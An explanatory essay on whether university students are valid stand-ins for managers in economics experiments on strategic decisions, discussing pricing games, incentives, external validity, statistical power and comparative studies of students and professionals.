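# Students as stand-ins for managers in experiments on strategic decisions

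## Laboratory games and the people who play them

Economists use laboratory games to study strategic decisions, in which the best choice depends on what other people do. They design a simple game, recruit volunteers to play it and pay each player according to the result. Most of the volunteers are university students, but the research is often about managers who set prices, bid for contracts or decide whether to enter a market. An experimenter who draws conclusions about managers from how students play is using the students as a surrogate, a group studied in place of the one the experimenter wants to know about.

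A recent experiment on pricing software is a typical case. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people set prices in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, telling each player that he or she represented a firm. The researchers have pricing managers in mind when they introduce the problem, but their players had the profile of undergraduates. The average age was about 24, and for roughly two thirds the highest qualification was the Abitur, the German school-leaving certificate that gives entry to university. From their play, the researchers concluded that regulators should be cautious in assuming that pricing algorithms help firms to keep prices high.

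In *Scientific Inference from Field and Laboratory Economic Experiments*, Tan, Zhao and Zizzo (2023) compared the main claims of 520 experimental papers with the people who had taken part. The papers were published in 21 leading economics journals in 2018 and 2019. In 314 of them, the experiment was a conventional laboratory study of university students, and the claims generally reached beyond students. One paper, for example, drew a general conclusion about how investors respond to the risk of bankruptcy from an experiment with students in Turkey. Papers on experiments outside the laboratory more often limited their claims to the occupation or group that had taken part, but even in the best categories only about 60% did so. Tan, Zhao and Zizzo say that each wider claim needs an inference that the data alone do not supply, but they do not say that the wider claims are wrong.

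Some experimenters defend the use of stand-ins by arguing that the task resembles real work. For *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and had them set up pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on the software that small online sellers use. They concede that their participants "are not professional marketplace sellers" but reply that the work closely mirrors what such sellers do. When they later have language models play the same game, they compare the models with these participants, whom they call "human sellers". *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) makes a bolder analogy, likening its players to a few startups that launch at the same time with limited funding. It likens players with experience of the game to established companies,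 which treats some extra rounds in a laboratory as a substitute for years in business.

### A small pricing game

In the game that Normann and colleagues used, two players each represent a firm. The firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. A computer plays 60 customers, each of whom buys one unit from the cheaper firm as long as the price is no higher than 4. If the two prices are equal, each firm sells 30 units. The players choose their prices at the same time, in whole numbers from 0 to 5, and a player's profit is price times units sold. The table gives one player's profit in talers, the laboratory's currency. It leaves out prices of 0 and 5, which never earn a profit.

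| Own price | Rival charges 1 | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 3 | Rival charges 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 180 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

If both charge 4, each earns 120, and no other pair of prices gives them a higher total. But either player could drop to 3, win all the customers and earn 180. If both charge 3, each earns 90, but either could earn 120 by cutting to 2. If both charge 2, each earns 60, and a player who cut to 1 would still earn 60, so neither gains by cutting. Economists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by changing only his or her own choice. In a single round of this game, both charging 2 is an equilibrium, and so is both charging 1 or both charging 0.

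When the game is repeated, high prices can also be an equilibrium, provided that each player thinks about how the other will respond. This literature calls such thinking strategic play. In the experiment, each round had a 95% chance of leading to another against the same rival, for an average of about 20 rounds. If a player knows that the rival will charge 4 until someone undercuts, and 0 for ever after, undercutting earns 180 talers once and nothing later. Staying at 4 earns 120 in every round, or 120/(1 − δ) in expectation, where δ is the chance of another round. Staying is at least as good as undercutting whenever δ is one third or more, and at 95% it earns an expected 2,400 talers, compared with 180 from undercutting.

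Researchers run the experiment by changing one feature of the game and comparing the results. Each version is called a treatment. In one, players set their own prices; in another, they could let an algorithm set them; in a third, they could get the algorithm's recommendation and overrule it. Each version had 100 participants, who played five of these repeated games. By the fifth, the average market price was 3.12 where players had no algorithm, 0.40 lower where they could delegate pricing, and 0.90 lower where they could get recommendations. The average of 3.12 is a level, which is the amount of a behaviour under given conditions, while the two differences are treatment effects. A researcher may want to generalize either kind of result to managers, but the two may not apply equally well to them.

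A treatment effect is meaningful only if the people in one treatment do not differ systematically from those in another. Experimenters ensure this through random assignment. Hillenbrand and colleagues, for instance, randomly assigned each participant to one of six dashboards. Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, add that the experimenter also knows and controls the payoffs, the order of moves and what each player knows, which nobody can do inside a real firm. Random assignment and control make the comparison between treatments valid, but they do not show whether pricing managers would have reacted in the same way.

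The other standard feature of the method is payment by results. Normann and colleagues paid one euro for every 140 talers earned in one of the five repeated games, plus 6 euros for turning up, and participants earned 18.61 euros on average. Croson (2005), in *The Method of Experimental Economics*, explains that economic theories predict what people do when they face certain payoffs, so players in a test must actually face those payoffs. What people say they would do is not evidence for or against the theories. Croson also cites Smith and Walker's survey of 31 experimental studies, which found that rewards reduced the scatter of choices around the predicted outcome in virtually all cases.

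Economists also tend to keep the story out of the instructions. Croson gives three reasons. A general theory should hold whatever the story is; a story means different things to different players, which adds noise; and it may bias all players in the same direction. For example, people who dislike lawsuits may avoid an option called "going to court" but choose the same option when it is called A. Neutrality is a matter of degree. Normann and colleagues call their instructions neutral, although they use the words "firm", "product" and "customer". The instructions mention no particular industry and give no hint that a high price might be wrong. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods* (2026), thinks that the profession has become too attached to abstract wording, because a meaningful description can help players understand a complicated task. The wording matters for comparisons of students with managers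 because a business description may mean more to a manager than to a student.

### Games that test theories and games that teach

The term "strategy game" can refer to an experiment that tests a theory or a business simulation that teaches management. The pricing game above is an experiment of the first kind. It is simple, its equilibria are known in advance, and its players earn money. In a business simulation, players run an imaginary firm on a computer over several periods, usually as part of a course, and must make many connected decisions at once. A simulation looks far more like a manager's job, but it seldom has one correct solution against which to judge a player.

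The line between laboratory games and teaching games is not sharp, because teachers use the simple games too. The Economics Network's *Case 4* is a computerised price-competition game for the classroom, much like the one above, and the teachers who recommend it have run it with everyone from sixth-formers to corporate executives. Teachers and researchers have different purposes, however, so they treat awkward behaviour differently. The notes for *The Competition Game*, another teaching exercise, advise instructors not to put a whole class into a single market, because some players would probably spoil the lesson by trying to harm their competitors instead of maximising their own profit. Normann and colleagues saw very similar behaviour in players who kept undercutting a rival's algorithm although it cost them money, but they treated it as a finding and took it as a sign that people like to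 come out ahead of their opponent.

### Who takes part

An experiment's subject pool is the population it recruits from, and the standard pool in economics is undergraduate volunteers. Croson notes that economists prefer to recruit across the whole university and avoid their own classes, where students may have just learned the theory under test. Business schools supply two further groups. MBA students are graduate students of business, often with a few years of work experience. Executive MBA students are working managers who study part-time, and some researchers count them as students while others count them as managers. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, lists a comparison of undergraduates with executive MBA students among the studies of professionals. Managers in the ordinary sense, people whose paid job includes making business decisions for an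 organisation, are the rarest participants.

The share of experiments that use students depends on which experiments are counted. Reuben, Li and colleagues (2021) classified the experimental articles that seven prominent economics journals published from 2000 to 2020. Experiments with students in a university classroom or laboratory made up 47.1%, and field experiments, in which people make the kinds of decisions they regularly make, another 35.1%. Fréchette, Sarnoff and Yariv (2022), in *Experimental Economics*, found an online treatment in about 5% of the laboratory-type experiments in the top five journals between 2010 and 2014, and in 23% between 2015 and 2019. But most of the online work involves no strategic interaction, so the shift away from student laboratories has been smaller for games between players than the totals suggest.

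Students are also relatively careful players. Fréchette and colleagues report a study by Gupta and co-authors that included games in which one action was best whatever the other player did. Choosing any other action probably meant that the player was not paying attention. Such choices made up 14% of the total in the university laboratory, 19% on Prolific and 60% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

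Using students can also be justified in principle. A theory of price competition applies to anyone who faces the payoffs it describes, so Croson concludes that students are as good a test of it as anybody else. She makes an exception for experiments that test a policy, where it makes sense to recruit the people the policy will affect. One team, for example, used farmers to compare ways of allocating water rights in Georgia. Researchers have long disagreed about how strong the argument from generality is.

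### Why researchers seldom recruit managers

Fréchette names four drawbacks of working with professionals: cost, availability, poor replicability and loss of control. Professionals cost more because an executive's time is worth much more than a student's. Availability also affects which professionals are studied. Published experiments have used sports-card traders, fruit pickers, tree planters and footballers, often because the researcher happened to know some. Samples can be tiny. An early and much-cited study by Burns in 1985 compared nine wool buyers with nine students. Fréchette found 13 studies that had put both undergraduates and professionals through standard laboratory procedures to test economic theories.

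He regards replicability as the more serious problem. If researchers suspect that a result with students depends on a detail of the instructions, they can easily change the detail and run the experiment again. Charness and co-authors did this in 2004 with a game in which employers offer wages and workers choose how hard to work. Workers in such games tend to respond to generous wages with extra effort. When the instructions included a simple table of the payoffs, the extra effort fell substantially, so part of the earlier result had come from players who misunderstood the game. Researchers might not have checked this if the original players had been executives, who are hard to recruit.

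Experimenters can also lose control over how participants interpret a game. People who are not used to written instructions and abstract problems may understand it differently from what the experimenter intended, and professionals sometimes behave as if they were at work even where the rules of work do not apply. Fréchette calls this both instructive and, at times, a nuisance. Researchers testing a theory lose a clean test, but those studying managers may learn something about them.

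### Paying students and managers

Even a researcher with willing executives and a large budget has to decide how much to pay them. Croson estimates that an undergraduate will think hard about a problem if the right decision earns about 20 dollars more than the wrong one. A professional may need far more, and some high earners may not respond to any sum an experimenter can afford.

Experimenters cannot give students and executives both equal pay and equal motivation when the two groups value their time differently. For example, if a student values an hour at 15 euros and an executive values it at 150, a payment of 20 euros is worth 80 minutes of the student's time but only 8 minutes of the executive's. If both get 20 euros and the executive plays carelessly, the cause may be the small reward rather than anything about managers. Paying the executive 200 euros would match the value of the time,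 but the two groups would then play for different stakes, and a hundred executives would cost 20,000 euros instead of 2,000.

Early studies made little attempt to give students and professionals the same incentives. In Burns's experiment, the students played as part of a course exercise, followed by an essay worth 10% of their assessment, and were told to maximise their profits if they wanted to understand the exercise. The wool buyers were told that the "best" trader would be revealed at the end. Whatever their occupations, people who want to learn from a market may well trade differently from people who want to win. As Fréchette observes, any difference between the two groups could be due to the incentives. Most later researchers have either paid both groups the same or paid the professionals more.

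Fréchette considers a 1999 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in China the most serious attempt to address the problem. They compared students with managers from the textile industry and paid the students on two scales. By Fréchette's account, one of the game's equilibria was worth 30 yuan a game on the lower scale, about $3.75 at the time, and 150 yuan on the higher. An associate professor then earned 1,200 yuan a month, and the vast majority of the managers less than 2,000, so the higher scale offered everyone a substantial sum. All the managers played on the higher scale, so Cooper and colleagues could compare them with students at equal pay, but could test the effect of higher pay only on students. The fivefold increase made students in the role of firms play more strategically at first, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the session.

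## What it takes for one group to stand in for another

Whether students can stand in for managers depends on what the researcher wants to learn. A regulator who wants to know how many firms would keep prices high needs students who behave as managers do. A theorist may only need students who react to a change in the rules as managers would. The results from two groups can agree in four ways, each usually harder to achieve than the one before.

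The weakest standard, same conclusion, requires both groups to lead the researcher to the same answer to the study's question. The next, same direction, requires the treatment to move behaviour the same way in both groups. The third, same size, requires it to move behaviour by the same amount. The strictest, same level, requires the two groups to behave alike in every treatment and so guarantees the other three.

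An invented example shows how students can meet one standard and fail the next. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a written warning about fines would bring the share of firms charging a high price below a quarter. An experimenter has students play a pricing game and gives half of them the warning. Of the students who get the warning, 40% charge the high price, compared with 60% of the rest. The experimenter concludes that a warning is not enough. The table compares the students' results with four possible results for managers.

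| | No warning | Warning | Effect of the warning | What the students get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 60% | 40% | −20 points | |
| Managers, if only the conclusion agrees | 70% | 75% | +5 points | A warning is not enough |
| Managers, if the direction agrees too | 80% | 70% | −10 points | Warnings lower prices |
| Managers, if the size agrees too | 80% | 60% | −20 points | Warnings cut high pricing by 20 points |
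| Managers, if the level agrees too | 60% | 40% | −20 points | Everything |

In every row, well over a quarter of the managers still charge the high price after the warning, so the regulator gets the right answer. But if the managers' share rose from 70% to 75%, a paper's conclusion that warnings discourage high prices would be wrong about managers. Whether two effects are the same size can also depend on how they are measured. A fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 60% to 40% are both 20 points, but the first removes a quarter of the high pricing and the second removes a third.

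The first standard is more demanding for some questions than for others. If the regulator had asked whether warnings lower prices at all, students would have given the correct answer as long as warnings moved their prices in the same direction as managers' prices. If the question had been how many managers charge high prices, students would have had to charge high prices at the same rate as managers.

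An experiment on students can closely estimate how a change affects another group's behavior but misestimate how common that behavior is. Fréchette describes an experiment by Huck and Müller that compared students in Tilburg with a representative sample of the Dutch population. Both groups faced the Allais problem, a set of choices between lotteries in which many people violate the standard economic theory of decisions under risk. When the imaginary prizes rose from at most 25 euros to millions, violations became more common by 30.6 percentage points among the students and by 28.2 in the representative sample. But at any given prize size, the representative sample violated the theory about 15 percentage points more often than the students did.

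### A test with senior managers

Trottier and Gordon (2018), in *Students as Surrogates for Managers*, judged students as stand-ins by whether an experiment led to the same conclusion with them as with managers. They used an accounting experiment that Trottier had carried out with 118 Canadian managers, most of them owners, general managers or chief executives, and gave it to 103 business students who had taken a fourth-year course in accounting theory. The average manager was 48 and had worked for 26 years, while the average student was 23 and had worked for four.

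Participants read about Fred, a fictional manager whose machinery had lost about $300,000 in value. The accounting rules required him to record the loss, which would reduce the company's reported profit, but there was a 5% chance of the value recovering within three years. Participants rated how likely Fred was to record the loss, from 1 (not likely) to 7 (very likely). In some versions Fred had a bonus based on profit, and in some he could reverse the loss later if the value recovered. The results are only indirect evidence about strategy games, because participants judged someone else's behaviour and had no opponent to anticipate.

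| Fred's situation | Managers' average rating | Students' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, permanent loss | 3.93 | 3.31 |
| Bonus, reversible loss | 5.25 | 5.07 |
| No bonus, permanent loss | 4.83 | 4.18 |
| No bonus, reversible loss | 5.24 | 4.75 |

Both groups thought a bonus would tempt Fred to leave out a permanent loss. Taking the bonus away raised the rating by 0.90 among managers and 0.87 among students. Both also thought the temptation would largely disappear if he could reverse the loss later. A researcher who wanted to know whether making losses reversible encourages honest accounts would have got the same answer from either group.

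The levels were less alike. Students gave lower ratings in all four situations, averaging 4.37 overall, against 4.85 for the managers. If the two groups were the same, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Trottier and Gordon used a threshold of 10% and so counted the difference as statistically significant, although many researchers would have used 5%. They still judged the students to be suitable surrogates because, they argued, using students does harm only when it leads to a wrong conclusion.

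The published figures conflict on whether the effects were the same size in both groups. In the table, making the loss reversible raises Fred's rating when he has a bonus by 1.32 among managers and 1.76 among students. When Trottier and Gordon analysed the groups in separate regressions, the effect was larger among managers, at 2.05 against 1.76. When they analysed both groups together, the effect was 0.95 larger among students. The experiment therefore supports using students for its main conclusion but does not establish which group reacted more strongly.

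Part of the gap in levels may come from the mix of men and women in each group rather than from management experience. Women gave lower ratings than men in both groups, and they made up about half of the students but only about a fifth of the managers. If the students had matched the managers' mix, their average would have been about 4.6 and the gap would have been less than half as large. A researcher studying the effect of managerial experience would want to make that adjustment, but someone forecasting managers' answers might not, because the mix of men and women is part of what makes the two populations different.

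### Why a theory can be tested on students

Croson's argument that students can test a general theory as well as anybody else has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Economists put forward a theory of, for example, price competition as true of anyone who faces certain payoffs and has certain information.
2. Students in a well-designed experiment face those payoffs and have that information.
3. The students' behaviour is therefore evidence for or against the theory.

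Falk and Heckman defend student samples by observing that most economic models make predictions that do not depend on the subject pool. Researchers can therefore test such models on students, but how much they learn about managers depends on the result. If students violate a model's predictions, the model does not hold for everyone, whatever managers do. If students conform to them, the model has survived a test, but managers may still violate them.

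If a theory fails with students, a defender could give up the first premise and say that the theory was only ever about experienced businesspeople. That would excuse the failure, but the defender could then no longer cite successes with students as support. The second premise can also fail, because students who misread the payoffs are not playing the game that the theory describes.

In *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) draw stronger conclusions from a failed laboratory test than from a successful one. If a variable does not have its predicted effect in a controlled laboratory, they think it unlikely to have that effect in a more complicated setting. A successful test should raise confidence in a theory, but testing should continue. They quote the economist Arthur Schram, who points out that engineers do not put passengers on a new aircraft as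 soon as it has flown well in a wind tunnel.

A change that has no effect on students in the laboratory may still affect managers. In the Chinese experiment that Fréchette considers the most careful about pay, describing the game in business language did not change how students played the role of firms, but it led managers in the same role to play more strategically.

A forecast about managers also requires that managers not differ from students in any way that would change the result. The theory cannot establish this, because the forecaster still needs to know whether managers behave as the theory predicts. *How (un)informative are experiments with students for other social groups?* (Grüner, Lehberger and colleagues, 2022) cites Cason and Wu, who, like Croson, make an exception for policy questions and recommend using professionals for them.

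### The debate over external validity

Economists call a result externally valid if it holds for people, tasks and settings other than those studied. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, described external validity as a critical assumption behind many laboratory experiments and gave reasons to doubt it. They argued that behaviour in the laboratory depends on five things besides the money a choice brings in: moral considerations, the experimenter's scrutiny, the context of the decision, who takes part, and the size of the stakes.

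They summarised the argument in a formula for the satisfaction, or utility, that a person *i* gets from an action *a*:

U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)

A player choosing an action considers both the money it brings and its moral cost or benefit. The value of the money depends on the stakes. The moral cost or benefit also depends on the stakes, as well as on the social norm against the action and how closely other people are watching. A player who feels watched will give up more money to do what seems right. If business rewards people who put more weight on money, students will look more generous in an experiment than the people who compete in markets.

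The formula does not predict which group will be more generous. Levitt and List mention an experiment in Costa Rica in which chief executives were more trusting than students. They suggest that the executives may be more trusting in everyday life, may react more strongly to being watched, or may have faced stakes so small for them that generosity cost almost nothing. Comparing the two groups' levels of trust cannot separate these explanations.

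Only one of the five concerns is about the subject pool, so replacing the students with managers would leave the other four. Even the problem of who takes part would remain, because managers also choose whether to volunteer. Only 7.8% of the managers Trottier invited completed the accounting experiment. Levitt and List report that some sports card dealers refused to join one of List's laboratory experiments. These dealers later behaved less generously in their ordinary trade than those who had agreed, although the samples were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

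Falk and Heckman replied that the same difficulty affects every kind of evidence. They write an outcome, Y, as a function of everything that influences it:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

X₁ is the feature that the experimenter changes, such as the warning in the invented example. The other variables include the rules of the game, the payoffs and the characteristics of the players. In general, the effect of X₁ depends on the values of all the others. It is the same size everywhere only if the function splits into two separate parts:

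Y = φ(X₁) + g(X₂, …, X_N)

If this holds, replacing students with managers changes g, and therefore the level, but not the treatment effect. Managers whose high pricing falls from 80% to 60% fit the formula because they are 20 points above the students with or without the warning, but managers whose high pricing falls only to 70% do not. If the treatment also differs in strength, for instance because the real warning mentions larger fines, a researcher can simply scale the effect up only if φ is a straight line.

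Falk and Heckman conclude that applying a result to a new population requires a model of how the populations differ, unless the experiment reproduces the population and question of interest. This applies to field experiments too. Researchers may learn no more about textile managers from studying sports-card dealers in a real market than from studying students.

Getting the direction right requires much less. Kessler and Vesterlund point out that as X₁ increases, Y only has to keep moving in the same direction, and the other variables must not reverse the relationship. They argue that most experimenters never claimed to get more than the direction right. An experimenter who finds that one type of auction raises more money than another does not expect the difference to be the same size outside the laboratory. Kessler and Vesterlund also think the two sides disagree less than they appear to,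 because Levitt and List had written that the direction of an effect is likely to carry over even where its size does not.

According to Kessler and Vesterlund, the economist Colin Camerer distinguished a policy view of experiments from a scientific view in his reply to Levitt and List. On the policy view, an experiment should forecast behaviour in a particular setting, so external validity is crucial. On the scientific view, it should uncover general principles, and it does not matter whether the result holds in any particular setting. Kessler and Vesterlund object that a principle is general only if it also applies in other settings with similar features.

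Camerer also argued that an experiment on currency trading can be informative even if students behave differently from professional traders, as long as the difference is about the same in the laboratory as in the market. A researcher who knew the size of that difference could correct for it, but measuring it in the market would require students who trade there. Camerer added that there was no evidence against the external validity of experiments designed to mirror a particular setting. Al-Ubaydli and List responded in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that economists have run too few field experiments linking the laboratory to the settings of interest to draw strong conclusions.

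Kessler and Vesterlund know of no case in which the differences under debate, such as scrutiny, reversed the direction of an effect, but they describe cases in which laboratory and field results were opposite. In laboratory experiments, auctions in which even losing bidders pay raised more for charity than other methods did. In the field they raised less, because many potential donors stayed away, which the laboratory players could not do. Sealed-bid auctions earned more than falling-price auctions in the laboratory but less in an online field study, apparently because the price fell much more slowly online.

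In both cases they blame a missing economic feature, not the laboratory method. That is a reasonable defence of laboratories, but it doesn't help much in making a forecast, because the original experimenters did not realise that the missing feature mattered. The direction of a student result is more likely to hold for managers than its size, but the direction could still reverse if managers have an option or information about their rivals that the students lacked.

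### When a study finds no difference

Many comparisons of students with professionals find no significant difference between the groups. This can mean that the groups are alike or that the study was too small to detect a difference. The second possibility is serious because professionals are hard to recruit.

Burns compared nine wool buyers with nine students, which is too few people to reliably detect any but a large gap between the groups. Such gaps can be measured in standard deviations, which describe how much individuals vary. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. With nine people in each group and the usual 5% threshold for significance, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is 1.4 standard deviations or more. A gap that large would put the average professional above about 92% of the students.

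Burns did find clear differences, but a study of that size would miss most differences that matter in practice. Even if the two groups had the same average, the 95% confidence interval (the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data) would run from about one standard deviation below zero to one above. The problem is worse in a market game because traders who bid against one another affect each other's choices, so nine traders do not provide nine independent observations.

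Comparing the treatment effects of students and managers takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect in one group. To detect an effect of half a standard deviation in one group, an experimenter needs about 64 people in each of two treatments, or 128 in all. To detect a difference of that size between the students' effect and the managers' effect, the experimenter has to compare four averages instead of two. The extra averages add random error, so the experimenter needs about 128 people for each average, or 512 in all.

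Even that calculation is optimistic. Suppose the treatment moves students by half a standard deviation and managers by only a quarter. Halving the effect is a large difference in practice, but detecting it reliably would take about 2,000 people, half of them managers. None of the comparisons of students and managers described so far had close to that many participants.

Trottier and Gordon's study had 221 participants, a fairly large number for this literature. Managers reacted by 1.32 points and students by 1.76, but the spread of the ratings implies a margin of error of roughly 1.4 points either way on that 0.44-point difference. Managers' true reaction could have been much weaker than students', or somewhat stronger.

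Trottier and Gordon's advice about which students to recruit has the same problem, because a smaller group is less likely to show a statistically significant difference from managers. They found that students with less than five years of work experience gave significantly lower ratings than managers, averaging 4.03, and that those with more experience did not. The 31 students with five to nine years averaged 4.98, close to the managers, which is some evidence that they respond similarly. But only nine students had ten or more years, and they averaged 4.54. Trottier and Gordon also suggest that students with B and C grades may be better surrogates than those with As, but only 12 participants had a C.

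Falk and Heckman call sample size a red herring because statisticians have developed effective methods for small experiments and many experiments are now large. Those methods can prevent a researcher from mistaking chance for a real difference, but they cannot supply information that a small sample lacks, so they do not make a finding of no difference more reassuring.

An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another simply because the first sample is larger. Huck and Müller compared choices over small prizes that were actually paid with choices over imaginary ones. According to Fréchette, real payment raised violations by 4.4 percentage points in the representative sample and 3.1 points among students, and only the first increase was significant. This doesn't show that payment affects the public but not students, because the representative sample was more than six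 times as large as the student sample. When the researchers broke the representative sample into smaller demographic groups, the effect was no longer significant in 19 of 29 cases.

A researcher who wants to show that students are good surrogates should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then check whether the confidence interval rules out a gap that large. In the accounting experiment, the interval for the gap in average ratings runs from just below zero to about one point on the seven-point scale. A researcher who could tolerate an error of a point and a half could accept students on this evidence, but one who needed to be within half a point could not.

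### Counting the studies

To test whether students can stand in for professionals, reviewers have collected all the comparisons they could find. Fréchette judged that in nine of his 13 papers, professionals reacted to the forces at work in the game much as students did. Where the two groups differed, the professionals were more often the ones further from the theory's prediction. He attributes this to habits from work rather than a lack of sophistication. In his wider review, which also covers children, the elderly and representative samples, he found that most effects go in the same direction in every population and that almost all the differences are in size or level.

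An older review of behavioural research is less favourable to student samples. Gordon, Slade and Schmitt (1986), in *The "Science of the Sophomore" Revisited*, collected 32 studies in which students and other people had responded to the same situation. Most findings differed between the groups in the studies that tested the difference statistically, but in most of the studies without such a test, the researchers reported no major difference. As one explanation, Gordon and colleagues suggest that participants differed in how familiar they were with the task. Researchers may also have been more likely to report a test when they could already see a gap. Jerald Greenberg defended student samples the following year in *The College Sophomore as Guinea Pig*, a reply in the same journal.

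The two reviews disagree less than their totals suggest. Statistical tests of whether two groups gave the same answers usually compare levels, while Fréchette asked whether the groups responded to the game in similar ways. Trottier and Gordon list 22 earlier comparisons from accounting, marketing, management and economics. According to their list, students were poor surrogates in 12 and good ones in four. In the other six, the answer was unclear or depended on the task or the type of student.

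Trottier and Gordon's list and Fréchette's both include the experiment with Costa Rican executives. Trottier and Gordon classify the students as unsuitable. Fréchette reports that both groups sent money to a partner and got some of it back, and that the executives sent more. Whether the students are suitable therefore depends on whether stand-ins must match the amounts executives send or only the general pattern of their behavior.

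Two groups can show similar patterns of choices and still differ in ways that matter. *From the Field to the Lab* (Frigau, Medda and Pelligra, 2017) compares 240 economics students in Cagliari with a representative sample of 611 people in Sardinia who faced the same choices about sharing money, and describes the two patterns as extremely similar. The more popular option in each choice was nearly always the same in both groups. But when giving was costly to the giver, 29% of the representative sample gave, compared with only 11% of the students. When the gift was made worth more to the recipient, giving rose to 17.5% among the students and stayed almost unchanged, at 28%, in the representative sample. The groups therefore agreed on the majority choice but not clearly on the effect of a larger gift.

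Grüner and colleagues found a similar mixture when they compared German agricultural students with farmers, who run their own businesses. The groups did not differ in their aversion to risk. Among farmers, but not students, larger payments were associated with more trust and more willingness to return a kindness. Students were less impatient than farmers and less inclined to retaliate against unkind treatment, and Grüner and colleagues suggest treating the student figures for these two traits as a lower bound for farmers. Students can be useful in this modest way despite the gap between the groups, provided that the gap goes in the same direction in the next experiment.

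The largest comparison comes from political science, where researchers often use members of the public as stand-ins for politicians and officials. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer combined 162 pairs of treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions, and that many gaps in their attitudes come from the make-up of the groups rather than the elites' expertise, much as the share of women may explain part of the gap in Trottier and Gordon's ratings. Because he compared treatment effects, his analysis is more informative than a count of verdicts. But it concerns surveys of political elites, so it supports using students in place of managers only by analogy.

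A count of studies gives a study of nine people the same weight as one of several hundred, and it mixes professions. The 13 papers Fréchette reviews include experiments with nurses, shrimp fishermen and professional footballers as well as managers. A study's result can also change when its data are reanalysed. In the original analysis of the footballer experiment, the footballers' behaviour was closer to the theory than the students' was. In a later analysis of the same data, which Fréchette also describes, the students were closer in several respects.

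Students matched professionals in nine of the 13 papers, but that does not mean they have a 69% chance of matching managers in the next experiment. Even if the papers were a random sample of all possible comparisons, the true share of matches could be anywhere from about 39% to 91%. The sample is not random, because researchers chose the games and recruited the professionals they could reach. To apply the tally to a new game, a researcher would need to know why the groups differed in some of the earlier games and whether the same reason applies to the new one.

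## How managers differ from students

The managers in Trottier and Gordon's accounting experiment were twice as old as the students and had worked more than six times as long. They had also chosen a career in business and risen in it, and most were probably richer. A simple comparison of managers with students measures the combined effect of these differences. If managers in a pricing game undercut each other less often than the students, the experimenter cannot tell whether engineers of the same age would also do so, or whether the students would change after a few years at work.

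The table lists five differences, with one way each could change play in a strategy game and a design that would isolate it.

| Difference | Possible effect on play | Design that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Age and wealth | Older players may share more and reason fewer steps ahead; a given stake matters less to a rich player | Compare managers with other people of the same age and income |
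| Ability | Abler players may make fewer mistakes and look further ahead | Give everyone the same reasoning test and compare players with equal scores |
| Selection into management | Business may attract or promote people who are readier to compete or to trust | Test people before their careers begin and see who becomes a manager |
| Experience | Players may bring habits from work, whether or not these pay in the game | Assign practice at random, or compare managers of the same age who have spent different lengths of time in the job |
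| Expertise | Players may predict their rivals better and earn more | Measure managers' results on a similar task at work and see whether the best also earn most in the game |

The effects of age and expertise can cancel out. If age makes managers slower to work out a rival's next move and expertise makes them quicker, a comparison with students may find no gap even though both effects are large. Students would then be poor stand-ins for young managers with the same expertise and for older managers who are new to the work.

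### Age, wealth and ability

In *A comprehensive comparison of students and non-students in classic experimental games*, Belot, Duch and Miller (2015) had 63 students and 65 other local people play five games in a new laboratory in Oxford. The students were 23 years old on average and the others 34. On a short reasoning test with a maximum of 520 points, the students averaged 415 and the others 350.

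Three of the games involve giving up money for other people. In the dictator game, one player divides £10 with a stranger who has no say. In the trust game, a sender either keeps £10 or passes it on, in which case the receiver gets £30 and can keep it all or return half. In the public good game, four players each have 20 tokens and can put some into a project. Each token put in pays every player 0.4 tokens, so the contributor loses 0.6 but the group gets 1.6 in total.

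Players have little chance to be generous in the other two games. In the guessing game, the player whose guess is closest to two thirds of the average wins £20. Someone who expects the others to pick at random between 0 and 100 should guess 33, and someone who expects the others to reason that way should guess lower. In the auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder.

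| Choice | Students | Non-students | Gap after adjusting for ability, age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave nothing in the dictator game | 57% | 17% | 31 points |
| Sent nothing in the trust game | 65% | 18% | 55 points |
| Returned nothing in the trust game | 44% | 13% | 38 points |
| Put nothing into the project, round 1 | 24% | 9% | 10 points |
| Reasoned at least one step in the guessing game | 56% | 32% | 6 points |
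| Bid the item's value in the auction | 37% | 26% | 21 points |

Students came closer than non-students to what theory predicts for selfish, rational players in all five games, although the unadjusted gap in the auction could be due to chance. In the guessing game, the students' lead fell from 23 points to 19 when Belot and colleagues adjusted for test scores, and to 6 when they also adjusted for age. Much of the students' apparent strategic skill may therefore come from being younger, as they would also be than most managers. Age and test scores do not account for the gaps in the trust game. In the public good game, the gap is no longer clearly different from zero after adjusting for test scores alone.

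Non-students may have been more generous partly because they were confused. Fréchette points out that in every game, fewer non-students than students understood the instructions. The selfish choice in the sharing games is to give nothing, so a selfish player who makes a mistake can only give too much. Belot and colleagues doubt that confusion explains the gaps, because students and non-students differed widely even in the dictator game, which both groups understood best.

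Extending these results to managers is risky. The non-students came from shops, pubs, newspaper advertisements and the university's non-academic staff, and they had lower test scores than the students. Managers may well score as high as students or higher, so a researcher who used this sample to predict how managers' reasoning differs from students' could get the direction wrong.

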